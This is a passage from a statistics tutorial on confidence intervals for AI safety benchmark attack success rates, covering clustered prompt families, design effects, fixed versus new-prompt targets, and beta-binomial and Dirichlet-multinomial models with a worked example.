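A high ρ alone does not show that shared sources make a score unreliable. Qiu grouped the problems of another math benchmark, MATH-500, by subject and difficulty and got a ρ of 0.40. The grouping inflated the variance only when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from one draw to the next. When Qiu held the mix fixed, binomial-style intervals were no longer too narrow. The same reasoning applies to a safety benchmark that always includes 24 seed prompts per hazard category. Differences between hazards affect the score but add no sampling variation, because every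 version of the test has the same mix of hazards.

### Clustering in safety tests

Much less evidence exists for safety tests. The most detailed evidence comes from repeated attempts on the same harmful request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how often attackers succeed if they keep trying. It uses 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests, for each of 12 combinations of attack method, target model and judge. It models how success probabilities vary between requests with a Beta distribution, whose parameters α and β correspond to the a and b of the Beta prior in the previous section.

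These parameters determine ρ. A Beta distribution has mean p = α/(α + β) and variance p(1 − p)/(1 + α + β). Dividing the variance by p(1 − p), as in the formula for ρ above, leaves

ρ = 1 / (1 + α + β)

Feng and colleagues write that common attacks often have α below 1 and β below 2, which would put ρ above 0.25. Only two of their twelve published fits meet both conditions, though six have ρ above 0.25. The twelve values of ρ range from 0.06 to 0.63, with a median of about 0.23. The Beta distribution passed their goodness-of-fit check in nine of the twelve cases. The two lowest values of ρ belong to combinations in which only about 3% to 5% of attempts succeeded. Even at those values, 25 attempts per request would more than double the variance.

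*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) provides a rougher estimate. Five open models each answered 20 harmful scenarios three times in each of seven subject areas. Resampling whole model–scenario pairs instead of single responses made the confidence intervals about 1.4 times as wide. This implies a design effect near 2 and, with three runs per pair, a ρ of about 0.5. Part of that correlation reflects differences between the five models, so ρ for any one model could well be lower.

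To make the measured correlations comparable, the table shows the design effect each would produce in families of 25, the size used in the running example.

| Source | What one family contains | ρ | Design effect at 25 per family |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Zhou and colleagues | Runs of one programming problem | 0.74 | 19 |
| Qiu | Versions of one math template | 0.74 | 19 |
| Bugaud | Runs of one model–scenario pair | about 0.5 | 13 |
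| Miller | Translations of one math question | 0.28 | 7.7 |
| *Who Gets Named* | Answers to one prompt | 0.26 | 7.2 |
| Feng and colleagues | Attempts on one harmful request | 0.23 (median) | 6.5 |
| Qiu | Tasks from one software repository | 0.034 | 1.8 |

Llewellyn and colleagues measured dependence between different safety prompts by using the similarity of prompts and the models' results to infer how many distinct clusters each of four Garak attack sets contained. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. That factor is the number of prompts divided by the number of clusters, so it would equal the design effect only if the clusters were of equal size and all prompts in a cluster had the same outcome. If outcomes within a cluster were less correlated, less information would be lost. They also found clustered wording in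 ordinary benchmarks, with Hopkins statistics of 0.71 for the math test GSM8K and 0.90 for a set of world history questions, but did not estimate the number of independent samples there.

No one appears to have published a value of ρ for families of safety prompts that share a template or type of attack. Kaur's examples use an assumed value of 0.1, which gives a design effect of 3.4 for families of 25. Readers usually cannot calculate ρ because they lack the counts for each family. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures from frontier developers and found none that described the dependence between prompts. Model A's ρ of 0.198 is also invented, though it is well within the range that Feng and colleagues found for repeated attempts.

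The MLCommons jailbreak results allow a rough estimate of ρ. Averaged over eight models, the success rates for five broad types of attack ranged from about 12% to 36%. If the five types had equal weight, this spread would imply a ρ of roughly 0.06 to 0.08. The value for a single model and for individual attacks is probably higher, since averaging removes some of the variation. But even 0.06 would be a serious problem, because with 264 prompts per attack the design effect would be about 17. This calculation treats the eleven attacks as a sample from a population of attacks. If the aim is only to measure how a model handles those eleven, the differences between them are not a source of sampling error.

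## Which rate the interval is for: the tested prompts or new ones

As with the eleven MLCommons attacks, an evaluator may want model A's true rate on exactly these twenty families (the fixed-benchmark target) or its true rate over the wider population of families they represent (the new-prompt target). The estimate is 12% for both targets, but the intervals differ because they describe different repetitions of the test. Evaluators would collect new responses in either case, but they would keep the same families for the fixed-benchmark target and find twenty new ones for the new-prompt target. Whether an interval is too narrow therefore depends on the target.

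### Splitting the variance

Let family i have true success rate pᵢ. Its observed rate over m attempts varies around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m, and the pᵢ themselves vary from family to family. Write w for the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the within-family variance, and τ² for Var(pᵢ), the between-family variance. By the law of total variance, the overall rate from K new families has variance

Var(p̂) = (1/K) · (τ² + w/m)

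If the evaluators keep the same families, the pᵢ are constants and the τ² term disappears. The binomial formula uses p(1 − p), which equals w + τ². With a common denominator, the three variances are easy to compare:

- same families: w/(Km)
- binomial: (w + τ²)/(Km)
- new families: (w + mτ²)/(Km)

The binomial formula includes the between-family variance once. The correct variance for the fixed benchmark excludes it, and the correct variance for new prompts includes it m times. Whenever families differ and contain more than one attempt, the binomial interval is therefore too wide for the fixed benchmark, by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ), and too narrow for new prompts, by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

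For model A, the estimate of w is the within-family mean square from the previous section, 0.0857. Subtracting this from the between-family mean square of 0.615 and dividing by 25 gives a τ² of 0.0212.

| What a repeat of the test would change | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the variants and responses (20 families fixed) | 1.31 points | 9.4% to 14.6% |
| Binomial formula | 1.45 points | 9.2% to 14.8% |
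| The families too | 3.51 points | 5.1% to 18.9% |

The binomial interval is about 11% too wide for the twenty tested families and too narrow by a factor of 2.4 for new ones. The excess width is small because A's ρ is only about 0.2, so most of the variance lies within families.

More attempts per family would also reduce the fixed-family standard error much more than the one for new families. With 100 variants per family instead of 25, the first would fall by half, to 0.65 points, but the second would fall only to 3.32.

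### Both errors in one data set

Zhou and colleagues' repeated programming runs show both errors. The problems were the 100 most recent free ones on LeetCode, a practice site with an automatic judge, excluding one with missing responses. Each of the 16 models attempted each problem five times under each of two prompts, and a run counted as a success only if the site accepted the program.

Pooling the runs gives 495 outcomes per model and prompt, from which an analyst can compute a Wilson interval. Zhou and colleagues found this interval too narrow for new problems, by a median factor of 2.05 relative to their bootstrap interval, and too wide for the 99 tested problems, by a median factor of 1.96 relative to a normal interval with variance w/(Km). With their median ρ of 0.744, the formula 1/√(1 − ρ) gives an expected factor of 1.98 for the tested problems.

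The table gives the full widths of the intervals for four of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Same 99 problems | Pooled binomial | New problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.4 | 6.9 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.1 | 8.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 1.9 | 8.4 | 18.6 |

Qwen-Turbo nearly always got the same result on all five runs of a problem, whether pass or fail. Its score on these 99 problems would therefore hardly change if the test were repeated, and the pooled interval was 4.5 times too wide for that score. The score was among the least certain as an estimate of performance on new problems.

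Zhou and colleagues also checked coverage by simulating 1,000 data sets for each of three models, drawing the problems' success rates from a Beta distribution matched to that model's results. The ranges below span the three models.

| Nominal 95% interval | Contains the rate for new problems | Contains the rate on the same problems |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pooled binomial | 60% to 72% | 99.6% to 100% |
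| Bootstrap over problems and runs | 95% to 96% | 100% |
| Fixed problems | 12% to 48% | 91% to 95% |

An evaluator who uses the new-problem interval for the fixed set gets a wider interval than necessary. The opposite mistake, using the fixed-set interval for new problems, is much worse because a nominal 95% interval can then miss the true rate most of the time.

The split also limits how much repeated runs can narrow the interval for new problems. Even unlimited runs of the same problems would narrow it by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on this benchmark is to estimate w and τ².

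### When the 500 prompts are fixed too

The figure of 1.31 points for model A is based on the assumption that a repeat of the test would use the same families but new variants. An evaluator might instead want the true rate on the exact 500 prompts. In that case, the only randomness is the variation in the model's responses to the same prompt, which the evaluator can't estimate from A's data because each prompt received only one response.

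The data are consistent with two opposite cases. If every prompt always gives the same result, a second run would again produce exactly 60 successes, and the standard error would be zero. If all the variants in a family share one success probability, a second run would vary as much as a run with new variants, and the standard error would be 1.31 points. Most real tests probably lie somewhere in between. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives an example of the first case, in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, so it scores 50% every time. Intervals designed for new problems are still substantially wide in this example, even though the score on those fixed problems has no sampling noise.

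A second response to each prompt would let us estimate how much the rate varies between runs on the same prompts. A prompt with success probability q gives two different outcomes with probability 2q(1 − q), so half the share of prompts with different outcomes is an estimate of the average of q(1 − q). If the outcome changed on 30 of A's 500 prompts, the estimate would be 0.03, and the standard error of a single run's rate would be √(0.03/500), or 0.77 percentage points.

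Evaluators can also remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word. Miller advises against doing so just to reduce the variance. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs no longer reduce the uncertainty about new questions. If the chances run from 1/3 to 1 instead, the average score also changes, from 67% to 75%. The fixed-prompt interval would then have zero width, but around a rate that users of the model at its normal temperature would not see.

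### Matching the target to the claim

NIST has given the two targets names. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, also known as NIST AI 800-3, call a model's performance on a fixed benchmark its benchmark accuracy, and its performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark its generalized accuracy. They tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. One common interval takes the standard deviation of the question scores and divides it by the square root of the number of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, this interval was valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST's summary says that no one formula fits every evaluation, and leaves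 it to evaluators to choose a target and state it. (The publication also recommends mixed models, which need more assumptions but can give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy.)

Ye argues that the rate on the fixed set of problems is the right target when the benchmark itself is of interest, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems. Ye's examples are a score on a published benchmark, a comparison of two models on the same problems, and an audit of a fixed collection. When the problems stand in for a wider population of tasks, Ye targets the rate on new problems.

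The fixed target suits a regression test. Suppose a developer updates model A and tests it again on the same twenty families, with fresh variants. If the update changed nothing, the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of √2 × 1.31, or 1.85 points, so a rise of four points would be hard to explain by chance. The new-family figure of 3.51 is wrong for this comparison because both tests use the same families. It would raise the standard error of the difference to 5.0 points and make the same rise look like noise. The narrower interval applies only to these families, so a developer who repairs their failures could pass the test while the model stays just as weak against other attacks.

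Rankings are harder to classify because readers can interpret them in two ways. The fixed target is enough to say that one model had a lower attack success rate than another on a named benchmark. But people use safety rankings to choose a model, and their users will send it other prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the participants, but claiming that the new treatment is superior also requires an inference from them to future patients. By the same reasoning, a ranking that calls one model safer should use the new-prompt target, even though both models were tested on the same prompts. The ranking will then often fail to separate adjacent models, as it did for 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on Zhou and colleagues' leaderboard.

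A claim about risk in deployment needs at least an interval for the rate on new prompts. Model A's 12% weights the twenty families equally, but real users may send mostly prompts that A handles well, and attackers can concentrate on the family where they find A weakest, such as number 20. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators write down a threat model before they compare rates. The threat model should define what counts as a successful attack, which harmful goals the rate averages over and how often each occurs, and what resources the attacker has.

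The tested prompts must also belong to the population that the evaluator names. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities; seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A new-prompt interval would account for the choice of prompts but would not correct this fault, because new prompts from the same source would have it too.

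Evaluators face a similar choice about the judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used three judge models to label 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' average verdicts accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall safety rate, while the wording of their instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. An interval for the rate under one named judge can leave out these differences, but an interval for the rate across suitable judges has to include them. In Messing's simulations, intervals that allowed for new judges covered the result for a fixed panel 99% to 100% of the time, so they were too wide for that target.

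*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' language, shows how the same choice affects a reliability score. For a panel of three models, one standard reliability index rose from 0.90 to 0.96 when the analysis treated the panel as fixed. According to the tutorial, the higher figure supports only a claim about how those three models judge, and reports should state which claim they make.

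### Hand-written families as a sample

Critics of the new-prompt target can object that the families may not be a random sample of anything, because people wrote them, copied them from earlier benchmarks or built them around attacks that had already worked. The objection has a long history outside AI. Greenland (1990) argued that textbooks define inferential statistics in terms of probability and so encourage people to misread these statistics in studies without randomization. Greenland wanted researchers to rely more on describing their data or to use more realistic probability models, and thought both changes were probably necessary.

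Some evaluators acknowledge that treating their questions as a sample from a larger population is an assumption. Miller begins by supposing that the questions came from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. Zhou and colleagues used every free problem from one period, without sampling. They describe applying their results to new problems as an idealization, so they also report intervals for the fixed set of problems.

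The objection that evaluators wrote the families by hand instead of sampling them mostly doesn't apply to an interval for the tested prompts, because the model does choose its words with a random number generator. It does apply to the binomial interval for new prompts, which assumes that the evaluators drew all 500 prompts independently. That assumption is even less plausible than drawing twenty families independently. Anyone who rejects the wider interval because the families are hand-written should therefore also reject the binomial interval for new prompts.

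The new-prompt interval can still be read more modestly, as an estimate of how far the overall rate depended on which families the authors happened to write, based on how much A's success rate varies across the twenty families. This reading depends on the assumption that further families from the same authors, written in the same way, would vary about as much. Evaluators can argue for that assumption or test it by commissioning a few more families, but they cannot extend it to kinds of attack that the authors never thought of.

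The statisticians Jerome Cornfield and John Tukey described this division of labor in a passage that *Two spans of the bridge of inference* (2024) quotes. They imagined a bridge that crosses a river by way of an island. The span from the data to the island is statistical inference, and the span from the island to the far bank depends on knowledge of the subject. In their example, a geneticist studies flies of one race of one species. The statistical conclusions apply only to that race, but the geneticist usually extends them to the whole species or further, which is often wise. For model A, statistics can provide an interval for new families from the same authors, but people who study attacks have to judge whether those families resemble next year's attacks.

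Evaluators can also answer the objection by drawing a real random sample. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, treat the complete evaluation set as a finite population and select units from it with known probabilities. The interval's coverage then refers to repeated draws from an actual list rather than an imagined infinite population. The list might contain benchmark questions or a deployed system's conversations. Pinterest, for example, uses a daily random sample to monitor content that breaks its policies.

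With a finite list, the two targets become the ends of one scale. If evaluators draw K families at random from a list of F, the variance of the rate is

Var(p̂) = (1 − K/F) · τ²/K + w/(Km)

When the test includes every family on the list, the first term is zero and the formula gives the fixed-benchmark variance. When the list is very long, the formula approaches the new-prompt variance. If A's families were a random half of a list of 40 known templates, the standard error for the whole list would be 2.65 points, between 1.31 for the fixed benchmark and 3.51 for new prompts.

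These calculations depend on how the families were chosen, and collecting more data does not correct a biased choice. Kawano and colleagues showed this with PRISM, a data set of people's ratings of language model responses. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then analyzed the samples as if they were random. The bias remained as the samples grew, and coverage of the 95% intervals fell well below 95%. Kawano and colleagues warn that deployed conversations often reach human graders because of a complaint or a flag. Safety evaluators risk the same kind of bias when they choose families because those attacks broke an earlier model. The rate they measure may be too high for the wider population of attacks, and a correction for clustering would widen the interval without moving its center.

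## The Dirichlet-multinomial model

The intraclass correlation ρ is enough to calculate a standard error for new prompts, but not the probability of a particular result, such as eight of twenty families having no successful attacks. To calculate that probability, an evaluator needs a full probability model of the family counts. The Dirichlet-multinomial model is a common choice, and it also works when the judge uses more than two labels.

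### Two random draws

Suppose that the judge sorts every response into one of several outcomes, such as comply, partly comply and refuse. The model generates one family's counts in two steps:

1. The family draws a probability for each outcome, p₁, p₂ and so on, from a Dirichlet distribution. These probabilities add up to 1.
2. Each of the family's m attempts then falls independently into one of the outcomes with those probabilities. The counts x₁, x₂ and so on therefore follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes.

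Every new family repeats both steps. Attempts in the same family share one set of probabilities, while attempts in different families almost never do.

The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution from one probability to several. It has a positive parameter αⱼ for each outcome, and its density is proportional to

p₁^(α₁ − 1) · p₂^(α₂ − 1) · …

Let α₀ be the sum of the parameters. Averaged over all families, the probability of outcome j is πⱼ = αⱼ/α₀, so the relative sizes of the parameters determine the average rates. Their sum determines how much families vary around those averages. When α₀ is large, all families have nearly the same outcome probabilities, and when it is small, many families have one outcome almost every time.

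An evaluator sees only a family's counts, not its probabilities. To find the probability of the counts, one multiplies the multinomial probability by the Dirichlet density and integrates over every possible set of probabilities. The product has the form of another Dirichlet density, with parameters αⱼ + xⱼ, so the integral has an exact solution:

P(x₁, x₂, …) = [m! / ∏ xⱼ!] · [Γ(α₀) / Γ(α₀ + m)] · ∏ [Γ(αⱼ + xⱼ) / Γ(αⱼ)]

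Here ∏ means a product over the outcomes, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. (For a whole number m, Γ(m + 1) = m!.)

An urn gives the same probabilities without any integration. Fill it with αⱼ balls of color j, allowing fractions of a ball. Draw one at random, put it back with another ball of the same color, and repeat m times. After t draws, of which xⱼ had color j, the chance that the next draw has color j is

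(αⱼ + xⱼ) / (α₀ + t)

Each success in a family therefore raises the estimated chance of another, because it is evidence that the family has a high success rate. The language model under test does not change between attempts.

### How α₀ determines the correlation

Under a Dirichlet distribution, pⱼ varies between families with variance πⱼ(1 − πⱼ)/(1 + α₀). Since ρ is the variance of the family probabilities divided by πⱼ(1 − πⱼ),

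ρ = 1 / (1 + α₀)

The same relation held for the Beta distribution, with α + β in place of α₀. ρ is the same for every outcome. A ρ of 0.1 corresponds to an α₀ of 9, and a ρ of 0.5 to an α₀ of 1. The correlation of 0.74 between versions of one math template corresponds to an α₀ of 0.35.

The count of any one outcome therefore has the clustered variance derived earlier, and the covariance between two counts grows by the same factor. The moments of the model are:

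- mean of xⱼ: m · πⱼ
- variance of xⱼ: m · πⱼ(1 − πⱼ) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]
- covariance of xⱼ and xₖ: −m · πⱼπₖ · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The multinomial distribution has the same mean. Its variances and covariances are also the same, except that they omit the factor in square brackets, which is the design effect. As α₀ grows without limit, ρ approaches 0 and the counts become multinomial. As α₀ approaches 0, ρ approaches 1 and all m attempts in a family have the same outcome. With one attempt per family, the design effect is 1 for any ρ, so clustering cannot be detected from the counts.

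The design effect does not require a Dirichlet distribution. But with several outcomes, each could have its own ρ, so *New improved estimators for overdispersion in models with clustered multinomial data* (Alonso-Revenga, Martín and Pardo, 2015) assumes that ρ is the same for all of them. In the Dirichlet-multinomial model, ρ is always the same for all outcomes because they share one α₀.

Symbols differ between papers, which can cause errors. Alonso-Revenga and colleagues write ρ² for the correlation called ρ here, and c for α₀. An evaluator who squared a correlation of 0.2 because of this notation would get 0.04 and, for families of 25, a design effect of 2.0 instead of 5.8.

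### A case with three outcomes

Suppose a model complies with 12% of harmful requests, partly complies with another 12% and refuses 76%. Let ρ be 0.2 and let each family have 25 attempts. Then α₀ = 1/0.2 − 1 = 4, and multiplying 4 by the three rates gives the parameters 0.48, 0.48 and 3.04. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8.

| Outcome | Parameter | Mean count per family | Variance, multinomial | Variance, Dirichlet-multinomial |
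|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Comply | 0.48 | 3 | 2.64 | 15.3 |
| Partly comply | 0.48 | 3 | 2.64 | 15.3 |
| Refuse | 3.04 | 19 | 4.56 | 26.4 |

Under either distribution, a family has three complying responses on average. The standard deviation is 1.6 under the multinomial and 3.9 under the Dirichlet-multinomial. The probability that the model refuses all 25 requests in a family rises from 0.1% under the multinomial to 11.8% under the Dirichlet-multinomial, which is an average of more than two families in a set of twenty.

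The covariance between the comply and partly comply counts is −25 × 0.12 × 0.12 × 5.8, or −2.1, compared with −0.36 under the multinomial. The correlation between the two counts is −0.14 under both models, because clustering multiplies the covariance and the variances by the same factor. The Dirichlet-multinomial always makes this correlation negative, which is a weakness if prompts that draw full compliance also tend to draw partial compliance.

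Any score that gives fixed weights to the outcomes has the same design effect. Suppose an evaluator counts full compliance as 1, partial compliance as ½ and refusal as 0, and the average score is 18%. With 500 independent attempts, the standard error would be 1.5 percentage points. With twenty families of 25 attempts, it is 3.7 points, or √5.8 times as large.

### Two outcomes: the beta-binomial

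An evaluator who wants only the attack success rate can merge partly comply with refuse. In the urn, this amounts to painting two of the colors the same. The urn still gains one ball per draw under the same rule, but now it starts with 0.48 balls for success and 0.48 + 3.04 = 3.52 for failure. The total is still 4, so ρ is still 0.2. A Dirichlet distribution with two parameters is a Beta distribution, and the two-step model becomes the beta-binomial:

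P(k) = C(m, k) · B(α + k, β + m − k) / B(α, β)

Here k is the number of successes in a family, α and β are the parameters for success and failure, and B(α, β) stands for Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β). For a plain success rate, then, the Dirichlet-multinomial and beta-binomial are the same model. (An estimate of ρ from all three sets of counts can still differ from an estimate based on the successes alone.)

Merging categories also provides a check on the formulas. If the evaluator combines comply and partly comply instead, the variance of the combined count is 15.3 + 15.3 − 2 × 2.1 = 26.4. This must equal the variance of the refusal count, and it does, because the combined count is always 25 minus the refusal count.

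With a mean of 12% and a ρ of 0.2, the beta-binomial closely resembles the results for model A. Under the urn rule, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after one success in a family is 1.48/5, or 29.6%. Among A's actual pairs of attempts, the figure was 29%. After 25 failures in a row, the chance falls to 0.48/29, or 1.7%.

Tripathi, Gupta and Gurland (1994), in *Estimation of Parameters in the Beta Binomial Model*, give a rule that makes the probabilities easy to compute. Starting from P(0), each one follows from the last:

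P(k + 1) / P(k) = (m − k)(α + k) / [(k + 1)(m + β − k − 1)]

The table uses it to show how many of twenty families should have each number of successes. The parameters are the rounded values above and were not fitted to A's counts.

| Successes in a family of 25 | Binomial, 12% | Beta-binomial, 12% and ρ = 0.2 | Model A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.8 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 1 to 4 | 15.7 | 7.9 | 7 |
| 5 to 9 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3 |
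| 10 or more | 0.01 | 1.6 | 2 |

Under the binomial model, nearly four families in five should have between one and four successes. Model A has more families both below and above that range than the binomial predicts, and the beta-binomial reproduces both excesses. When α is well below 1, as here, the most likely count is zero and the probabilities fall steadily as the count rises, a shape that Tripathi and colleagues call reverse J. Under the beta-binomial, about 22% of families would have a success probability below 1%, and about 3% would have a success probability above 50%.

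Feng and colleagues use P(0) to forecast the success of attackers who keep trying, since 1 − P(0) is the chance that at least one of m attempts on a request succeeds.

Other distributions have the same mean and variance but a different shape. Alonso-Revenga and colleagues describe one, from 1976 papers by Cohen and Altham, in which a share ρ of families give the same outcome on every attempt, while attempts in the other families succeed independently at the overall rate. With the same 12% and ρ of 0.2, the variance is again 15.3, but 2.4% of families would have 25 successes out of 25, compared with about 0.003% under the beta-binomial, and only 21% would have none. Both models give the same standard error, so the evaluator has to look at the individual family counts to distinguish them. A's pattern of many zeros and a gradual decline is closer to the beta-binomial.

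### From litters to survey tables

The beta-binomial came before the version with several outcomes. J. G. Skellam published on it in 1948, treating the chance of success as something that varies between sets of trials. According to Tripathi and colleagues, Skellam fitted it by maximum likelihood with the help of printed mathematical tables. Mosimann (1962), in *On the compound multinomial distribution, the multivariate β-distribution, and correlations among proportions*, extended the idea to several outcomes. Alonso-Revenga and colleagues credit Mosimann with the Dirichlet-multinomial formula. ("Compound multinomial" is another name for the same distribution.)

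Toxicologists had a similar clustering problem. In 1975 the statistician D. A. Williams studied experiments that tested a chemical's effect on pregnant laboratory animals by counting the pups in each litter that survived until the end of lactation. Pups in one litter share a mother and a womb, so their outcomes are correlated, and the survival rate differs from litter to litter. Williams modeled each litter's survival probability as a draw from a Beta distribution. In a safety evaluation, a litter corresponds to a prompt family and a pup to an attempt. The documentation for SAS, a statistics package, still uses litters to explain the model, and it warns that ignoring the correlation within litters overstates the precision of the estimates.

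Later researchers reached similar conclusions from other data. Tripathi and colleagues cite a 1986 paper by Kupper and colleagues, which found that ignoring litters can make the variances too small and advised against a binomial analysis of such experiments. They also cite Tarone's 1982 finding that tumor rates in untreated control animals varied more between past experiments than a binomial model would allow. For a planned infertility trial, Skurnick (1990) counted how many of each woman's six menstrual cycles included ovulation, so each woman corresponds to a family and her cycles to the attempts.

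Survey statisticians needed the version with several outcomes. In *Analysis of contingency tables under cluster sampling* (1980), Brier used the Dirichlet-multinomial for tables of survey answers from people sampled in whole clusters. The model gave a new justification for some of Altham's results and extended them to clusters of unequal size. Brier also showed that in large samples the usual chi-squared statistics follow a multiple of their ordinary distribution, so a simple adjustment corrects the tests.

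The same adjustment applies to refusal labels. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model's three outcome rates differ from a set of target rates and gets a chi-squared statistic of 12. If the attempts were independent, this would be significant, because the 5% threshold is 6.0. If the attempts instead come in families of equal size with a design effect of 5.8, the evaluator should divide the statistic by 5.8, which gives 2.1, well below the threshold.

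### Dirichlet priors that do not correct for clustering

Evaluation papers also use Dirichlet distributions as Bayesian priors, which readers can easily mistake for clustering corrections. Whether a prior corrects for clustering depends on how often the model draws a set of probabilities and whether the interval allows for families outside the test.

Bowyer and colleagues use a Dirichlet prior to get an interval for the F1 score, a measure of a classifier's accuracy that combines its true positives, false positives and false negatives. Each test item is one of these three or a true negative, and all items share the same four probabilities. The prior on these probabilities is a Dirichlet with all parameters equal to 1, the counterpart of the uniform Beta prior, and adding the observed counts to the parameters again gives the posterior. Bowyer and colleagues present this method for independent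 items, where it is sound.

If 60 of the 500 attempts in the three-outcome case above comply, 60 partly comply and 380 refuse, the posterior is a Dirichlet with parameters 61, 61 and 381. The 95% interval for the compliance rate runs from 9.4% to 15.1%, the same limits that Wilson's formula gave for 60 successes in 500 independent attempts. Both calculations use only the totals.

Changing the prior's parameters would not help, because a single shared draw adds uncertainty about the overall rate but no variation between families. With the same values of 0.48, 0.48 and 3.04, the standard error of the compliance rate is 3.5 percentage points if each family draws its own probabilities from this Dirichlet. If all 500 attempts share one draw, the prior adds only the equivalent of four attempts to the 500 real ones, and the posterior standard deviation is 1.4 points.

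The paper by Bowyer and colleagues includes a Dirichlet prior that ignores clusters, but it uses a beta-binomial model for clustered questions. In that model, each cluster t has its own success probability θₜ, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ). The overall rate θ corresponds to π here, and d to α₀.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, use a Dirichlet prior in a model that looks even more like the clustered one. They rank language models by repeated trials of the same questions, mostly from math competitions, and allow any number of graded outcomes with any weights. Each question has its own outcome probabilities and its own Dirichlet prior. All the prior's parameters are 1 by default, but an evaluator can add results from an earlier version of the model. Each question's counts update its prior to give a posterior, and the overall score is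 the average over questions.

With two outcomes, this prior makes each question's count beta-binomial with α = β = 1, so every count from 0 to m is equally likely before the test. The method therefore assumes an average success rate of 50% and a ρ of 1/3. A fitted beta-binomial would estimate both from the data.

Their uncertainty formula also has a different target, the fixed benchmark described earlier. Hariri and colleagues define the true ranking as the one that unlimited trials of the test's questions would produce. The variance of the score is the sum of the questions' posterior variances, divided by the square of the number of questions. It has no term for differences between questions because the score concerns only the questions in the test. The interval suits the fixed benchmark but would be too narrow for new questions.

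If we treat Model A's twenty families as questions and the 25 attempts in each as trials, the posterior standard deviation is 1.38 points. This is close to the 1.31 points found earlier for the same twenty families and far below the 3.51 points for new families.

The prior also shifts the estimate by adding one success and one failure to every family. A's rate becomes (60 + 20)/(500 + 40), or 14.8%, with a 95% interval of 12.1% to 17.5%, which just excludes the observed rate of 12%. With five attempts per family and the same observed rate, the estimate would be 22.9%. Hariri and colleagues prove that under the uniform prior their ranking always matches the ranking by plain averages, so the shift is harmless for ranking models with the same number of trials. It matters more when the goal is to report the rate itself, as in most safety reports, and the true rate is low.

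An interval for new families has to include the variation between draws from the Dirichlet distribution. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the distribution's parameters from the spread of the family counts instead of fixing them in advance.

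## Fitting the model and computing its interval

To compute an interval for new prompt families, an evaluator has to estimate the average success rate and how much it varies between families. The simplest method uses only the spread of the family counts. Maximum likelihood and Bayesian methods use the whole beta-binomial formula. For model A, all these methods give intervals more than twice as wide as the binomial one, but the intervals lie in different places.

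### Moment estimates

The first method takes five steps:

1. For each family i, record the number of attempts mᵢ and the number of successes xᵢ. Keep the families with no successes. Let K be the number of families and n the total number of attempts.
2. Estimate the rate as p̂ = Σxᵢ/n.
3. Estimate ρ by analysis of variance, as shown earlier. If family sizes differ, replace m in the formula for ρ with (n − Σmᵢ²/n)/(K − 1).
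4. Compute the variance of the rate from the family totals: Var(p̂) = K/[(K − 1)n²] · Σ(xᵢ − mᵢp̂)²
5. Take the square root to get the standard error, and form the interval p̂ ± t · SE, where t comes from Student's t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

For A, each family's expected count is 3, and the squared deviations from it add up to 292. The variance is 20/(19 × 500²) × 292 = 0.00123, so the standard error is 3.51 percentage points. The interval runs from 5.1% to 18.9% with the normal multiplier of 1.96, and from 4.7% to 19.3% with the t multiplier of 2.093 for 19 degrees of freedom.

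Step 4 does not use ρ, so the interval does not depend on step 3. The evaluator should still report ρ, because others need it to plan their own tests. The evaluator can also compute the interval by multiplying the binomial variance by the design effect, as before. This gives A almost the same standard error, 3.49 points.

*A Comparison of Some Approximate Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion* (Saha, Miller and Wang, 2015) describes both methods and also adapts Wilson's interval. The adaptation is equivalent to replacing n in Wilson's formula with the effective sample size n/D. For A, the adapted interval is 6.7% to 20.5%. Like the ordinary Wilson interval, it can't extend below zero.

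Bowyer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no readily available frequentist methods for clustered questions of this kind, apart from clustered standard errors and the bootstrap. In fact, Saha and colleagues had compared fifteen intervals for clustered yes-or-no data ten years earlier, mostly with medical uses in mind. (How well such intervals cover the true rate is a separate matter, which takes simulations to settle.)

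### Why the number of families sets the degrees of freedom

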